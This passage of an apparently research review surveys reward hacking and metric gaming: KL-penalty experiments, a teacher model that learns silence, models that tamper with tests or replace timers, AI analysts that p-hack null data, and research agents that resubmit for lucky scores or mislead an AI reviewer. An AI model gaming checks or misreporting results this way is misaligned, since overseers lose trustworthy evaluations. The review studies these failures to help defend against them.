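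The diabetes results fit the theory best. Penalties on situations and actions together closed more than 80% of the gap between the base policy and an agent trained on the true reward. Penalties on situations alone closed 49% to 61% of it, and penalties on actions alone closed none. In the pandemic simulation, even the best penalty, which covered only situations, closed just 21% of the gap. Penalties on situations alone worked badly for traffic, where one version barely beat the base policy and the other varied wildly between runs. No single penalty was best everywhere, and whether a penalty used KL or chi-squared usually mattered less than whether it compared situations, actions or both.

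These figures somewhat overstate how well all the penalties work, because finding the best strength requires measuring the true reward. Chi-squared penalties and penalties on situations worked over a wider range of strengths. Laidlaw and colleagues did not report training the chatbot on the "true" reward, because a model that optimized it hard enough gamed that too.

### A teacher that says nothing

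A strict limit on divergence can also fail. Cohen and colleagues found this when they had the language model Mixtral-8x7B play a teacher talking with a student. An unmodified copy of the model played the student and also served as the reference policy. A separate model scored how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and the teacher's reward was the sum of these scores. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

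The researchers first tried the usual penalty per token, but had difficulty finding a strength that worked. Once the teacher discovered a sufficiently rewarding strategy, the penalty became negligible, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this stopped the teacher from learning at all. So they built a limit on divergence into the model itself, which guaranteed that the total over a conversation stayed within 10 or 20 nats.

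With a divergence budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. A silent teacher tended to get a silent student, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which scored 0.5 points. Silent exchanges are short, so the teacher could fit many into one conversation, and it switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more. The first few silences used much of the budget. After that, the reference policy also predicted more silence, so continuing added little divergence.

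The 10-nat limit was too tight for the teacher to change the spacing, and it could keep the conversation only partly silent, even using almost all 10 nats. GPT-3.5, another language model, compared the conversations and judged the reference policy better than the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time and better than the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time. It judged the 10-nat teacher better than the 20-nat teacher in 82% of comparisons. Tightening the limit therefore reduced the damage, but even the tighter limit produced a worse teacher than no training did.

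Ten nats correspond to odds of about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 of the human conversations a developer might collect has a teacher who repeatedly responds to a student with silence. If they are right, the trained teacher stayed within 10 nats of the model but moved further than that from the people the model imitates. When conversations were longer but the total budget was the same, the teacher was silent about as often with 10 nats and more often with 20, even though the divergence per token was lower.

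The experiment has no unconstrained teacher for comparison, so we can't tell how much gaming the budgets prevented. The researchers discarded one of their four 10-nat runs because the teacher in that run had not learned to raise its reward much.

### One wrong answer or many

Silence was an exploit that worked in any conversation. In an experiment by Li, Pandey and Chen, the result depended on whether an exploit worked everywhere or only in one place. They trained a transformer with about 100,000 parameters to multiply two digits from 2 to 9, a task with 64 questions. The model had only 100 possible answers, so they could calculate the exact probability of each one at every step instead of estimating it from samples.

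For each of the 64 questions, the checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. The researchers varied how many questions shared the same wrong answer. At one extreme, each question had its own wrong answer, which the checker rejected on the other 63. At the other, a single wrong answer, such as 97, earned full reward on all 64. The checker accepted one wrong answer per question in both cases, so a simple audit of its error rate could not have distinguished them.

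Before reinforcement learning, the reference model was right 44% of the time, and 12.8% of its rewarded answers were wrong. Earlier training had deliberately included a few of these rewarded wrong answers. If reinforcement learning only filtered out unrewarded answers, the wrong share of rewarded answers would stay at 12.8%. Without a KL penalty, that share fell to 2.5% when each question had its own rewarded wrong answer, and accuracy reached 97.4%. When all questions shared the same rewarded wrong answer, the share rose to 16.0% on average, and accuracy reached only 84.0%.

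That rise from 0.128 to 0.160 is weak evidence by itself, because the share of rewarded answers that were gamed ranged from 0.02 to 0.56 across the ten final models, and half of the runs finished below the reference model. Other training settings gave a much clearer result. Tripling the learning rate increased the share by 0.600. Under GRPO, a common method for training reasoning models, the share rose by 0.663, to about four-fifths. Under plain gradient descent, practically every rewarded answer was wrong and accuracy fell to zero, while the checker passed nearly 99% of answers. Giving each question its own wrong answer did not always reduce gaming, which still grew at the two highest learning rates under the original method.

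Li and colleagues trace the difference to the parameters that all 64 questions share. When 97 earns a reward on one question, the update makes 97 more likely on the others as well. If those questions also accept 97, they push in the same direction, and if they reject it, they push it down. In a simplified version of their analysis, the main part of the push on a wrong answer is proportional to

u − V

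where u is the fraction of questions that accept the wrong answer and V is the fraction of the model's answers that currently pass. A wrong answer that half the questions accept gains ground while the model passes 40% of the time, and loses ground once the model passes more than 50%. Other effects in their network were about as large, so the formula indicates a direction and not a size. To test the explanation, they gave each question its own copy of the network. The dependence on sharing almost disappeared. Even with one wrong answer accepted everywhere, the separate copies gamed less than the reference model did and reached an accuracy of 0.959.

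They then added a KL penalty to the runs where each question had its own wrong answer. At a beta of 0.3, the share of gamed answers rose to 0.128, back to the reference model's level, and accuracy dropped from 0.978 to 0.821. About two-thirds of that loss comes from the restored gaming, which would have limited accuracy to about 0.87 even if every answer had passed the checker. The remaining 5 points or so come from answers that the checker rejected but the penalty kept the model from abandoning.

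The same pull toward the reference model should reduce gaming where training would have amplified it. A penalty can therefore help or hurt, depending on what training would have done without it. A developer who sees only the pass rate can't tell which, because the pass rate was high in both cases.

Research agents have exploits of both kinds. Replacing the timer inflates the speedup on any task, while a memorized answer helps with only one recording. If the multiplication result carries over to research agents, unpenalized training would tend to spread the timer exploit and remove the memorized answers, and an anchor would be most useful against exploits that work everywhere. Developers might do better by removing those exploits from the evaluation harness. In a further test, deleting the shared wrong answer from the checker gave an accuracy of 0.987, compared with 0.909 for deleting an equal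 number of scattered wrong answers. At a higher learning rate, the gap was 38 points. But the network is very small, the researchers planted the wrong answers instead of letting the model discover them, and they have not tested the idea on a large language model.

### Is distance itself the problem?

A KL penalty uses distance from the reference policy as a sign that the model may be gaming its metric. Three other methods address errors in the metric more directly, which helps distinguish between harm caused by distance and harm caused by those errors.

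The most direct test is *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025). They adjusted a reward model so that it still agreed with the human preferences in its training data but gave low scores to whatever answers an optimizer would pick. In each round, a language model wrote 64 answers, and an update lowered the score of the highest-scoring one relative to an ordinary answer. Answers that the human data clearly supported could keep a high score, because lowering it would have made the reward model disagree with the data.

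They then trained a model to summarize online posts, and another language model compared its summaries with human ones.

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate | Divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 nats |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 nats |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 nats |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 nats |

A model 114 nats from its reference was as good as one held to 9 nats, so distance alone does not ruin a model, but the extra distance brought almost no improvement. The pessimistic method had a clearer advantage on a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, where its true score was 98.3, compared with 91.8 for the usual KL penalty. The method still depends on human data. Its theoretical guarantee applies only to behavior that the preference data cover well, so it may help little with a new kind of research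 result unlike anything people have rated.

A second approach, gradient regularization, looks at how sharply the score changes. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reasons that if two nearly identical answers get very different scores, and real quality changes smoothly, at least one of the scores must be wrong. Gaming would then often sit on narrow peaks of the metric. The method subtracts a penalty for a steep gradient, meaning a score that changes quickly as the model's parameters change:

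expected score − γ · ‖gradient of the expected score‖²

The weight γ sets the strength of the penalty, and the formula contains no reference policy. In one test, models learned to solve school math problems, and their answers were graded either by an exact check or by a small language model. The table shows true accuracy.

| Scoring and model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
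|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact check, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Exact check, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| AI judge, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| AI judge, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

Without a penalty, models learned to fool the judge with superfluous brackets and invented formatting tags, and the larger model almost stopped giving correct answers. The KL penalty prevented most of this. With the exact check, where there was less to exploit, the KL penalty did not help and lowered the smaller model's score by 8 points. The gradient penalty did best in all four cases.

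The same paper reports experiments that reset the reference policy during training. On a summarization task, resets raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter model from 62.2% to 78.1%. They also helped two other models but made almost no difference to a fourth. With the first model, weakening the penalty for moving away from the original reference never worked as well, although in theory some weaker penalty should lead to the same best policy as several resets. The result therefore depended on how training proceeded as well as on how far it let the model move.

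Gradient regularization can't detect an exploit that gives a steady high score over a wide range of behavior and, according to the paper, might even favor one. This could matter for research, because a replaced timer seems to be such an exploit. It reports the same short time however the rest of the program changes. Nobody appears to have tested the method on that kind of exploit.

The third method keeps the KL penalty and improves the metric. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, ask which outputs experts should check before training begins. A sample of the model's current outputs will probably miss an error that affects only rare ones, and optimization can then make those outputs common. Their method, envelope sampling, instead considers a range of plausible corrections to the current judge. It gives each output the highest probability that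 any model trained on one of the corrected judges would assign to it, then rescales these probabilities to add up to one. Experts check outputs sampled with these probabilities, so they see more of the outputs that training might amplify.

In one experiment, a model wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients, and an AI judge scored how complete they were. The judge rewarded notes that recorded vital signs, even when the model had invented them. The researchers used eight checked notes to rewrite the judge's instructions, with a stronger AI model standing in for a physician. After training, 19.8% of notes contained three or more invented vital signs when the eight came from the model's ordinary output, compared with 1.0% when they came from envelope sampling. The rate before training was 1.6%.

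A second experiment used trivia questions on which the user had stated a wrong answer and the judge favored agreeing with the user. The model initially gave the wrong answer 3.1% of the time. Optimizing against the judge raised this rate to 37.7%, despite a KL penalty with a beta of 0.25. The rate was still above 33% after corrections from 256 ordinary samples, but it was 2.1% after corrections from 256 envelope samples. Both cases used the same reference policy and penalty, and differed only in which answers were chosen for checking.

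Envelope sampling assumes that the judge is not too far from the truth, which developers usually can't verify. The trivia experiment also calculated the ideal trained policy instead of training a model. Still, the experiment suggests that scarce expert time in research is better spent reviewing the results a hard-optimizing agent would produce than a random sample of its current work.

### Where the experiments agree

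Across these settings, optimizing hard for a flawed metric often left a model worse than it was before training, and a KL penalty usually prevented the worst of the damage. The penalty hurt performance when the metric was hard to game or training was already reducing the gaming. It lowered the smaller model's accuracy with the exact mathematics check, the win rate with the pessimistic reward model, and multiplication accuracy when each question had its own wrong answer. A developer who has closed most of the loopholes in an evaluation harness can therefore expect less benefit from an anchor, which may still reduce performance just as much.

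Applying these results to research agents requires a good deal of inference. The language models in these experiments wrote short answers, notes or conversations, and could not run code, read a scoring script or edit a file. Their reference policies imitated ordinary human text, not the work of expert researchers. The traffic, pandemic and diabetes simulations are closer to research in one respect, because early decisions determine what the agent faces later. In two of the three, the standard penalty on actions avoided disaster but produced almost no improvement over the base policy.

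## How often human researchers game metrics, and what models inherit

Anchoring an agent to a reference policy protects against gaming only to the extent that the reference policy rarely games the metric. If the policy is built from expert researchers' behavior, that depends first on how often the experts game metrics. Nobody seems to have measured this in the situations that research agents face. The closest evidence is what scientists in other fields admit to, the patterns in their published results, and how reliable machine learning's own contests and benchmarks have been.

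### What researchers admit

In psychology and economics, researchers who game a metric usually game the p-value, the probability of a result at least as strong as the observed one if there were no real effect. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as significant. Trying several analyses and reporting one that passes is called p-hacking.

John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices with Incentives for Truth Telling*, asked 2,155 psychologists at American universities whether they had ever used any of ten such practices. For some respondents, truthful answers raised a donation to charity. Admissions in that group included these:

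| Practice | Share who had ever done it |
|---|---|
| Leaving some measured outcomes out of the paper | 66.5% |
| Checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data | 58.0% |
| Reporting only the studies that "worked" | 50.0% |
| Excluding data after seeing how that changed the result | 43.4% |
| Presenting an unexpected finding as predicted | 35.0% |
| Falsifying data | 1.7% |

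These figures are a poor estimate of an anchor's gaming rate. Only about a third of the psychologists who received the survey answered it, and a person who dropped an outcome once in thirty years counts the same as one who does it in every paper. In *Questionable Research Practices Revisited*, Fiedler and Schwarz (2016) asked German psychologists how often they used the practices and got much lower estimates.

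Gopalakrishna and colleagues (2022) asked 6,813 researchers in the Netherlands, from all disciplines, about the previous three years. About half (51.3%) said they frequently engaged in at least one of 11 questionable practices, though some of these, such as poor supervision of junior colleagues, have nothing to do with metrics. An estimated 8.3% had fabricated or falsified data at least once. Selective reporting therefore seems common, unlike outright fraud. This is a problem for anchoring agents to human behavior, because selective reporting is also the easiest kind of gaming for an agent to do at scale.

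### Traces in published results

Published p-values can reveal gaming without relying on researchers to admit it. *Star Wars: The Empirics Strike Back* (Brodeur et al., 2016) examined 50,000 tests from three leading economics journals and found too few p-values between 0.10 and 0.25 and too many just below 0.05. The excess made up 10% to 20% of the barely significant tests. *Methods Matter* (Brodeur, Cook and Heyes, 2020) compared methods across more than 21,000 tests. The distortion was worst for instrumental variables, a technique that leaves the analyst many choices, and much milder for randomized trials.

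Bunching of p-values just below 0.05 can't show that a particular paper was p-hacked, and some of it may come from journals rejecting insignificant results or authors rounding their figures. It also doesn't capture researchers who kept searching until their p-value was far below 0.05. Still, the difference between methods suggests that experts' rate of gaming varies with the method they use. They probably game more when a method leaves them more discretion, and a research agent that can freely choose its data, model and evaluation has a great deal of discretion.

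### Reused tests and a public ranking

Machine learning has a better record than this might suggest. Kaggle, a site that hosts prediction contests, shows contestants their score on one part of the test data each time they submit, then uses a hidden part to decide the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared the two scores in more than a hundred contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting to the visible part.

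In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) ran a similar check on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark that researchers had reused for years. They collected a new test set by the original procedure. Models scored 11 to 14 points lower on the new set but ranked in nearly the same order. Each point gained on the old test corresponded to slightly more than a point on the new one. If researchers had merely been fitting the old test, later gains on it should have carried over less to the new one. Later work attributed most of the drop to a subtle bias in how the new images were selected.

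*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes much worse behavior on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes between two chatbots' answers. The site let some companies test several private versions of a model and publish only the score they chose. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. A few large companies also received far more of the voting data than everyone else, and training on such data could greatly improve a model's results on the site. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis.

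These findings are compatible, partly because the size of the test matters. The best of 27 equally good models will score about two standard errors above its true quality. For a model with 75% accuracy on 50,000 images, that is only 0.4 points. On a ranking where each score has a standard error of 10 points, it is 20 points, which could easily change the order. Incentives also differed. Kaggle contestants knew that a hidden test would settle the result, so fitting the visible one could only hurt them. Chatbot Arena rewarded companies for testing several models privately and publishing only the best score, and companies did so. Kaggle's good record may therefore owe as much to the design of the contest as to the honesty of the contestants, and an agent that imitates those contestants elsewhere might not face a hidden test.

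### What experts do, publish and approve of

A model can learn from what experts do, what they publish or what they approve of, and the three differ. Published work is the easiest to collect, but it leaves out most failures. *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) followed 221 survey experiments from a program that recorded every study it ran. Strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than null results, and 60 percentage points more likely to be written up.

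Training on papers therefore gives a model few examples of how a good researcher behaves after several failed runs. The late violations in PostTrainBench suggest that this is when such examples would be most useful. Successful gaming is also hard to detect in papers. If a researcher tries twelve analyses and reports only one, the paper looks just like an honest one, and a model trained on it learns to present a single clean analysis.

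Records of what experts do, such as notebooks, code histories and abandoned runs, would include their failures as well as their questionable practices. A model trained on experts' approval learns their standards instead. The psychologists who admitted to a questionable practice mostly considered it defensible, so a reward model trained on their judgments would probably penalize invented data but not an unreported outcome.

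### A trace of gaming in the training data

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied a case where the contamination was small and unintentional. The task was a number puzzle in which the model had to combine given numbers with ordinary arithmetic to reach a target. The model received one file with the puzzle and another with the test, and could rewrite both. It could therefore earn the reward by solving the puzzle, changing the puzzle or making the test always pass, and the researchers could check exactly which it had done.

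The researchers first trained eight models on the puzzle by reinforcement learning alone. Two learned to game it, and the other six got better at solving it. They then trained the resistant models to imitate solutions written by a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, which is a common preparation step. They kept the 15,599 solutions that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, were gamed, because o4-mini had occasionally rewritten the test when it couldn't find an answer.

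After this preparation, the models still almost never gamed the metric. Reinforcement learning then raised the rate within 100 steps, and one 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, ended with a rate above 96%. It always tampered with the test, a method it had copied from the demonstrations, whereas a smaller model that had discovered gaming by itself changed the puzzle's target. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, the share of Qwen2.5-7B's passing answers that another model judged to be gamed rose from 3% to 38%.

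Some models gamed less after the same preparation. Llama 3.1-8B's gaming rate stayed near zero, and the rates of two smaller models stayed below 20%. When Khalifa and colleagues raised the share of gamed examples to 5–20% of a fixed set of 2,000, small models that had rarely gamed began to do so. As the share rose, they started sooner and usually gamed more often.

Removing the gamed examples before imitation training kept gaming near zero throughout reinforcement learning and produced the highest rate of real solutions of any method tested, about 78%. But this required an exact check of every example. The original filter kept every solution that passed the test, including gamed ones, which pass by definition. Publication filters research in much the same way, so gaming can be more common among published successes than among the attempts behind them. A model that imitates only the successes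 then learns from examples with that higher rate of gaming.

A KL penalty toward a model prepared like this would also be a weak defense, because the reference policy already contains the exploit. Human experts did not write these demonstrations, so the experiment doesn't measure how much gaming there is in expert data. But it does show that a model can learn an exploit even when it appears in the data at a rate most people would call negligible.

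### Wrong programs that were there before training

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, found a much less alarming result with programming tasks from a public benchmark. Each task comes with about three tests, and some wrong programs pass them all. Zhang rewarded one group of models using those tests and another using a stricter set of about a hundred per task. The training was otherwise the same, and neither group had a KL penalty. Zhang registered the main comparisons in advance, which limits the freedom to pick a favorable analysis.

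After 400 steps, the models trained on the weak tests did only 0.20 percentage points worse on held-out tasks, and the analysis ruled out a loss of more than about 0.75 points. The share of rewarded programs that failed the stricter tests barely changed, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. Zhang had also sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model, and these samples were good predictors of the tasks on which wrong programs would later be rewarded.

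Zhang also sampled the models before training to check for 11 recurring errors. For 9 of the 11, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common before training as after, among programs that passed the weak tests but failed the strict ones. This suggests that training preserved errors the models already made instead of teaching new ones, much as the filter result predicts. But Zhang did not preregister this check, and the count falls to 7 of 11 if the data are pooled differently.

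A preregistered run of 800 steps with two other model families also showed no growth, which partly answers the objection that 400 steps are too few. The result for one of those families is weak evidence, because the test would have missed a rise of about four percentage points some 63% of the time. All the models were also small, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

These programs read like honest attempts with bugs rather than cheating, and a search for signs of deliberate exploits found none. Only about 48% of the suspect programs in the main experiment were judged to be actually wrong in a detailed audit. Most of the others had failed because of errors or quirks in the stricter tests.

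Li and colleagues, whose multiplication experiment compared exploits that work on every question with ones that work on a single question, suggest that this distinction may explain why the two studies differ. Rewriting the test solves every puzzle, so each success reinforces the same trick, whereas a buggy program passes only its own task's tests. Li and colleagues haven't measured this effect in either study, and there are other possible explanations. Khalifa and colleagues used some larger models, let them edit the tests and had shown them the trick beforehand. The puzzle seems the closer match for research agents, because their exploits include edits to the evaluation harness.

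### Do AI analysts p-hack?

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, tested agents on a task closer to research. They simulated 100 randomized trials of an imaginary employment program, each with 2,000 participants and nine outcomes measured at 6 and 12 months. The program had no effect on any outcome. They asked agents for one "compelling, defensible finding" and let them choose the outcome, subgroup and regression.

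An analysis chosen in advance would be significant in about 5% of such datasets. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result in 54%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74%, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88% and GPT-6-Luna in 98%. If the 18 measurements were independent, testing each once and reporting the best result would give a significant result 60% of the time. Reaching 98% would take about 76 independent tests, so GPT-6-Luna probably tried many more analyses than one per measurement.

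The prompt encouraged some of this by asking for a compelling finding. It told the agents to discuss how exploratory the finding was, so an agent could follow its instructions and still report a misleading p-value. But Luna also reported significance in 97% of the datasets that the researchers made by taking data from three published studies and shuffling the treatment or inventing one.

The individual analyses were mostly sound. In a companion experiment, the agents' programs gave a significant result only 4.1% to 5.9% of the time on fresh data with no effect, as a valid test should. The agents' error was choosing the analysis after seeing the result, which a held-out evaluation would catch but a reviewer checking the method would not.

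To measure the selection directly, Gunsilius and colleagues reran Luna on random parts of each simulated dataset. Luna chose its original analysis again 10.1% of the time when that analysis looked at least as strong as before, and 0.31% of the time otherwise.

Luna's analyses of data from a famous study of minimum wages produced p-values that bunched just below 0.05, as economists' do. Two AI reviewers eventually judged 99.5% of those analyses methodologically sound. On the same data, Claude Sonnet 5.5's choice of analysis did not depend on significance. It declined to lead with its strongest result, on the grounds that the best of some 30 p-values would look more convincing than it was. However, the same model reported significant effects in 74% of the empty trials.

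Luna had also evidently picked up how careful researchers talk without picking up much of what they do. When it tested whether immigration reduces support for welfare, it called its extra regressions a "breadth check", then picked the outcome with "the clearest negative estimate". On samples where the analysis with that outcome looked as strong as it first had, Luna was 2.4 times as likely as usual to choose it.

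Other tests found weaker effects. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) cites two studies in which explicit prompting got agents to inflate their estimates, while hinting at a direction moved them only modestly. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), Claude Code and Codex analyzed the immigration question 20 times each. Giving them a researcher's prior belief changed their methods but not their average estimates or final verdicts. When Gunsilius and colleagues repeated an experiment that assigned agents political views, Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to find what its assigned view favored, but two newer models did not. One of the newer models, Luna, still p-hacked when asked for a compelling finding. Agents may be getting better at ignoring an assigned view while still responding to a demand for significant results.

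These results don't show that agents p-hack more than people, because no human analysts received the empty trials. Comparisons on other tasks are mixed. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), Bertran and colleagues found that AI analysts' results vary about as much as those of human teams given the same data. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) found that agents explore a narrower set of methods than human teams do. The bunching of p-values below 0.05 could come from agents imitating papers or from agents knowing where the threshold is.

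### Habit or cost

Even if experts rarely gamed their metrics, a model might not inherit what restrains them. A researcher may report a failed experiment out of habit, which a model can imitate. But the researcher may also fear getting caught or be too tired to try a twentieth analysis, and neither limit applies to an agent unless somebody builds it in.

There is some evidence for both explanations. In the Dutch survey, researchers who subscribed more strongly to scientific norms had somewhat lower odds of misconduct (an odds ratio of 0.79, barely distinguishable from no difference). The association was stronger for researchers who thought reviewers were likely to detect misconduct (0.62). These are correlations in self-reported data, so we can't tell from them which matters more.

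Some journals accept a study based on its plan, before anyone knows the result, which removes most of the reward for p-hacking. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) found that 44% of such papers in psychology supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of ordinary papers. Journals' preference for positive results accounts for some of the gap, and researchers may use the new format for riskier ideas. Even so, the gap is another hint that rewards, and not only habit, affect what researchers report.

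An agent that copies an expert's habit perfectly can still produce more false positives if it makes more attempts. Suppose an expert tries three analyses, stops because of fatigue and reports the best one. If the tests are independent, there is no real effect and the significance threshold is 5%, the expert gets a false positive 14% of the time. An agent that does the same with 30 analyses gets one 79% of the time, even though each step looks like something the expert would do.

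Developers can restore some of the missing penalty for gaming. Khalifa and colleagues subtracted part of the prepared Qwen2.5-7B's reward whenever it tampered with the files. Gaming fell below 20%, and the model kept getting better at solving puzzles. Instructions not to touch the test reduced gaming faster, but the rate of real solutions settled near 40% under the milder wording and fell to zero under the stricter wording. The penalty's effect also carried over to HumanEval, where nobody was checking for tampering, and the largest penalty cut the share of gamed answers there from 38% to 15%.

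## Research agents compared with and without human guidance

A direct test of anchoring would keep a research agent close to expert behavior in some runs but not others, and count how often it gamed its metric in each set of runs. None of the five closest studies does both. Three compare research agents given different kinds of human input, but only one of them reports gaming separately for each agent. The other two train models on judgments of research ideas.

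### Workflows designed by people and by AI

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared agents whose workflows came from people with agents whose workflows came from AI. The researchers work at Weco AI, a company that develops research agents. Their system, AIDE², started from a simple agent written by people and repeatedly rewrote its code. Each new version worked on a fixed set of AI research tasks with a fixed budget and could see a public score for each solution. The system used a private score on held-out data to decide whether to keep the rewrite. In eight days, it tried 99 rewrites and kept seven.

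Every version used the same language model, Gemini 3 Flash, so what the model had learned from people stayed the same. The rewrites changed the code around the model, including how the agent chose which program to improve next, what information it kept and what instructions it gave the model. Srikanth and colleagues compared the starting version and two later ones, from steps 47 and 85, with Weco's production agent, which people had developed over two years.

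The researchers measured gaming on a kind of task they had not used to choose the rewrites. The agents wrote GPU kernels, small programs for graphics chips, to replace standard components of a neural network. The outcome metric was each kernel's speedup when timed alone on a fixed test input. The researchers then put the kernels into programs that train three kinds of network and timed them again. A kernel counted as gamed if it was more than 2% faster alone and then either lost over half of that gain in training or crashed. For example, a kernel that was 40% faster alone would count as gamed if it was only 15% faster in training.

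There were 38 test cases, each pairing a kernel with a training program. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

| Agent | Designed by | Gaming rate | Gamed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting version | People | 55% | 21 |
| Version 47 | AI, from the starting version | 39% | 15 |
| Version 85 | AI, from the starting version | 32% | 12 |
| Production agent | People | 39% | 15 |

If the cases were independent, the drop from 21 to 12 would be about twice its standard error, so it is probably real. The final version and the production agent differ by only three cases, less than one standard error, so that gap is not evidence that the AI-designed agent games less. The table doesn't support the idea that human design keeps gaming low either, because people also designed the agent with the highest rate.

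The test detects gains that fail to carry over, but it does not show whether an agent exploited the fixed test input or honestly tuned a kernel for the only input it could see. The rate of gamed kernels can also fall because an agent finds fewer kernels that are faster even when tested alone, since only those can count as gamed. The final version was at least not a weaker agent in general. It matched or beat the production agent on four other benchmarks, ranging from programming contests to weather forecasting.

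### Why the later versions gamed less

Srikanth and colleagues do not identify which rewrites reduced gaming, but selecting rewrites by private score is one likely cause. The system rejected rewrites that improved only the scores an agent could see. About a quarter of the graded rewrites it rejected had beaten the current version on these public scores, though some were probably just lucky. This kind of selection favors agents whose gains carry over to unseen data, and the kernel test checks for something similar.

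The prompt is another possible explanation. Whenever the final version asked its model for code, it added a reminder that a hidden test would score the solution and that robust, general approaches were better. Li and colleagues found that agents rarely gamed under an explicit ban. The reminder is milder, but it may work in a similar way. Their observation was preliminary and had no measured rates, so it is only weak support. A simple test would be to repeat the kernel tasks without the reminder.

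The search method may also matter. The starting version always tried to improve its highest-scoring program, so once an exploit took the lead, most later programs would build on it. The final version divided its effort among five strategies and regularly tried to improve its best program with a different one. The final version also had a rule against picking lucky high scores, but that rule is an unlikely cause, because the researchers replayed the held-out runs and found that it had never changed which program the agent chose.

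In one case, the system repaired an evaluation harness whose scoring script crashed on all of a task's test cases whenever one failed. The final version included a patch for this. Srikanth and colleagues remark that the system fixed the fault instead of exploiting it. But crashes lowered the score, so fixing the fault also raised it. The episode doesn't show what the system would do about a fault that raised its score.

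None of these possible causes makes an agent behave more like a human expert. If one of them explains the result, the study supports using hidden tests and clear instructions but provides little evidence about anchoring.

### Starting from a researcher's idea

Anthropic varied a more recognizable form of human guidance. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents look for ways to train small language models out of ten bad habits, including deception and sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. For up to 48 hours, the agents proposed training methods, spent about 30 minutes of computing time on each, and shared their results.

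The outcome metric combined three to five safety benchmarks for each habit. On each benchmark, it measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score a method closed:

(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The evaluation then took the geometric mean of these fractions, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. It also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

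Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten habits, and could spend up to eight hours on each idea. Agents started from one of these ideas in 30 runs and chose their own direction in 30 others on the same habits and models. The guided agents had to implement the idea faithfully before changing it. Their prompt described the idea as "your anchor", but they could drop it after a fair trial if something else clearly worked better.

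The two groups reached similar scores. In Anthropic's April study, by contrast, agents made much more progress with different starting directions than without them. The August agents all began with a shared survey of published methods, which may have made further direction less useful.

The survey also gave both groups human research to follow. In the main runs, where agents chose their own direction, 98% of the methods for sycophancy followed an approach published in 2023. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey from one run, the best score fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, though a comparison of single runs is only suggestive. So the experiment compares agents that followed the literature with agents that also followed one researcher's idea, and it doesn't show what an agent would do without either.

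The ideas were also weak starting points. For three of the seven habits, no human idea both preserved the model's abilities and scored above zero. An agent that started from an idea scoring zero had good reason to move away from it. The researchers could not test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents tried around 150 methods per habit and kept the best.

A further experiment on jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving harmful answers, shows how quickly a starting idea can lose its influence. Chen and colleagues ran seven teams with no human idea, seven that shared one idea, and seven that gave each of their five agents a different idea. They sorted the proposed methods into eight families and measured their variety by entropy, which is 3 bits when a team uses all eight families equally. Teams with five ideas started at 1.9 bits and teams with one at 1.5, but the difference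 disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the runs, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, roughly the entropy when ten of every eleven methods come from the same family. The teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead, but within the margin of error.

These agents may not have stayed close to expert behavior for long, so giving them a starting idea is a poor test of whether such closeness prevents metric gaming.

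### What the cheating audit covered

After the runs, AI monitors read the agents' records, including their written reasoning, and flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%) as cheating. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases, agents made training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight they tried to mislead the AI reviewer that had to approve their code. Some cases involved more than one kind of cheating. Only one flagged method, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three on its leaderboard.

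The true rate may be higher, since even the best monitor in the HackBench tests missed some of the gaming. Chen and colleagues also caution that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

Neither the main text nor the appendices break the 39 cases down by kind of run, and the count may not include the guided runs. The paper's tallies of methods for the ten habits add up to 1,601 and closely match the numbers from the ten main runs. They include 586 methods for the three habits that had no human ideas. Another 60 runs would probably have added thousands more methods. If this reading is right, 2.4% is the cheating rate of agents that chose their own direction, and nobody has reported a rate for the guided ones.

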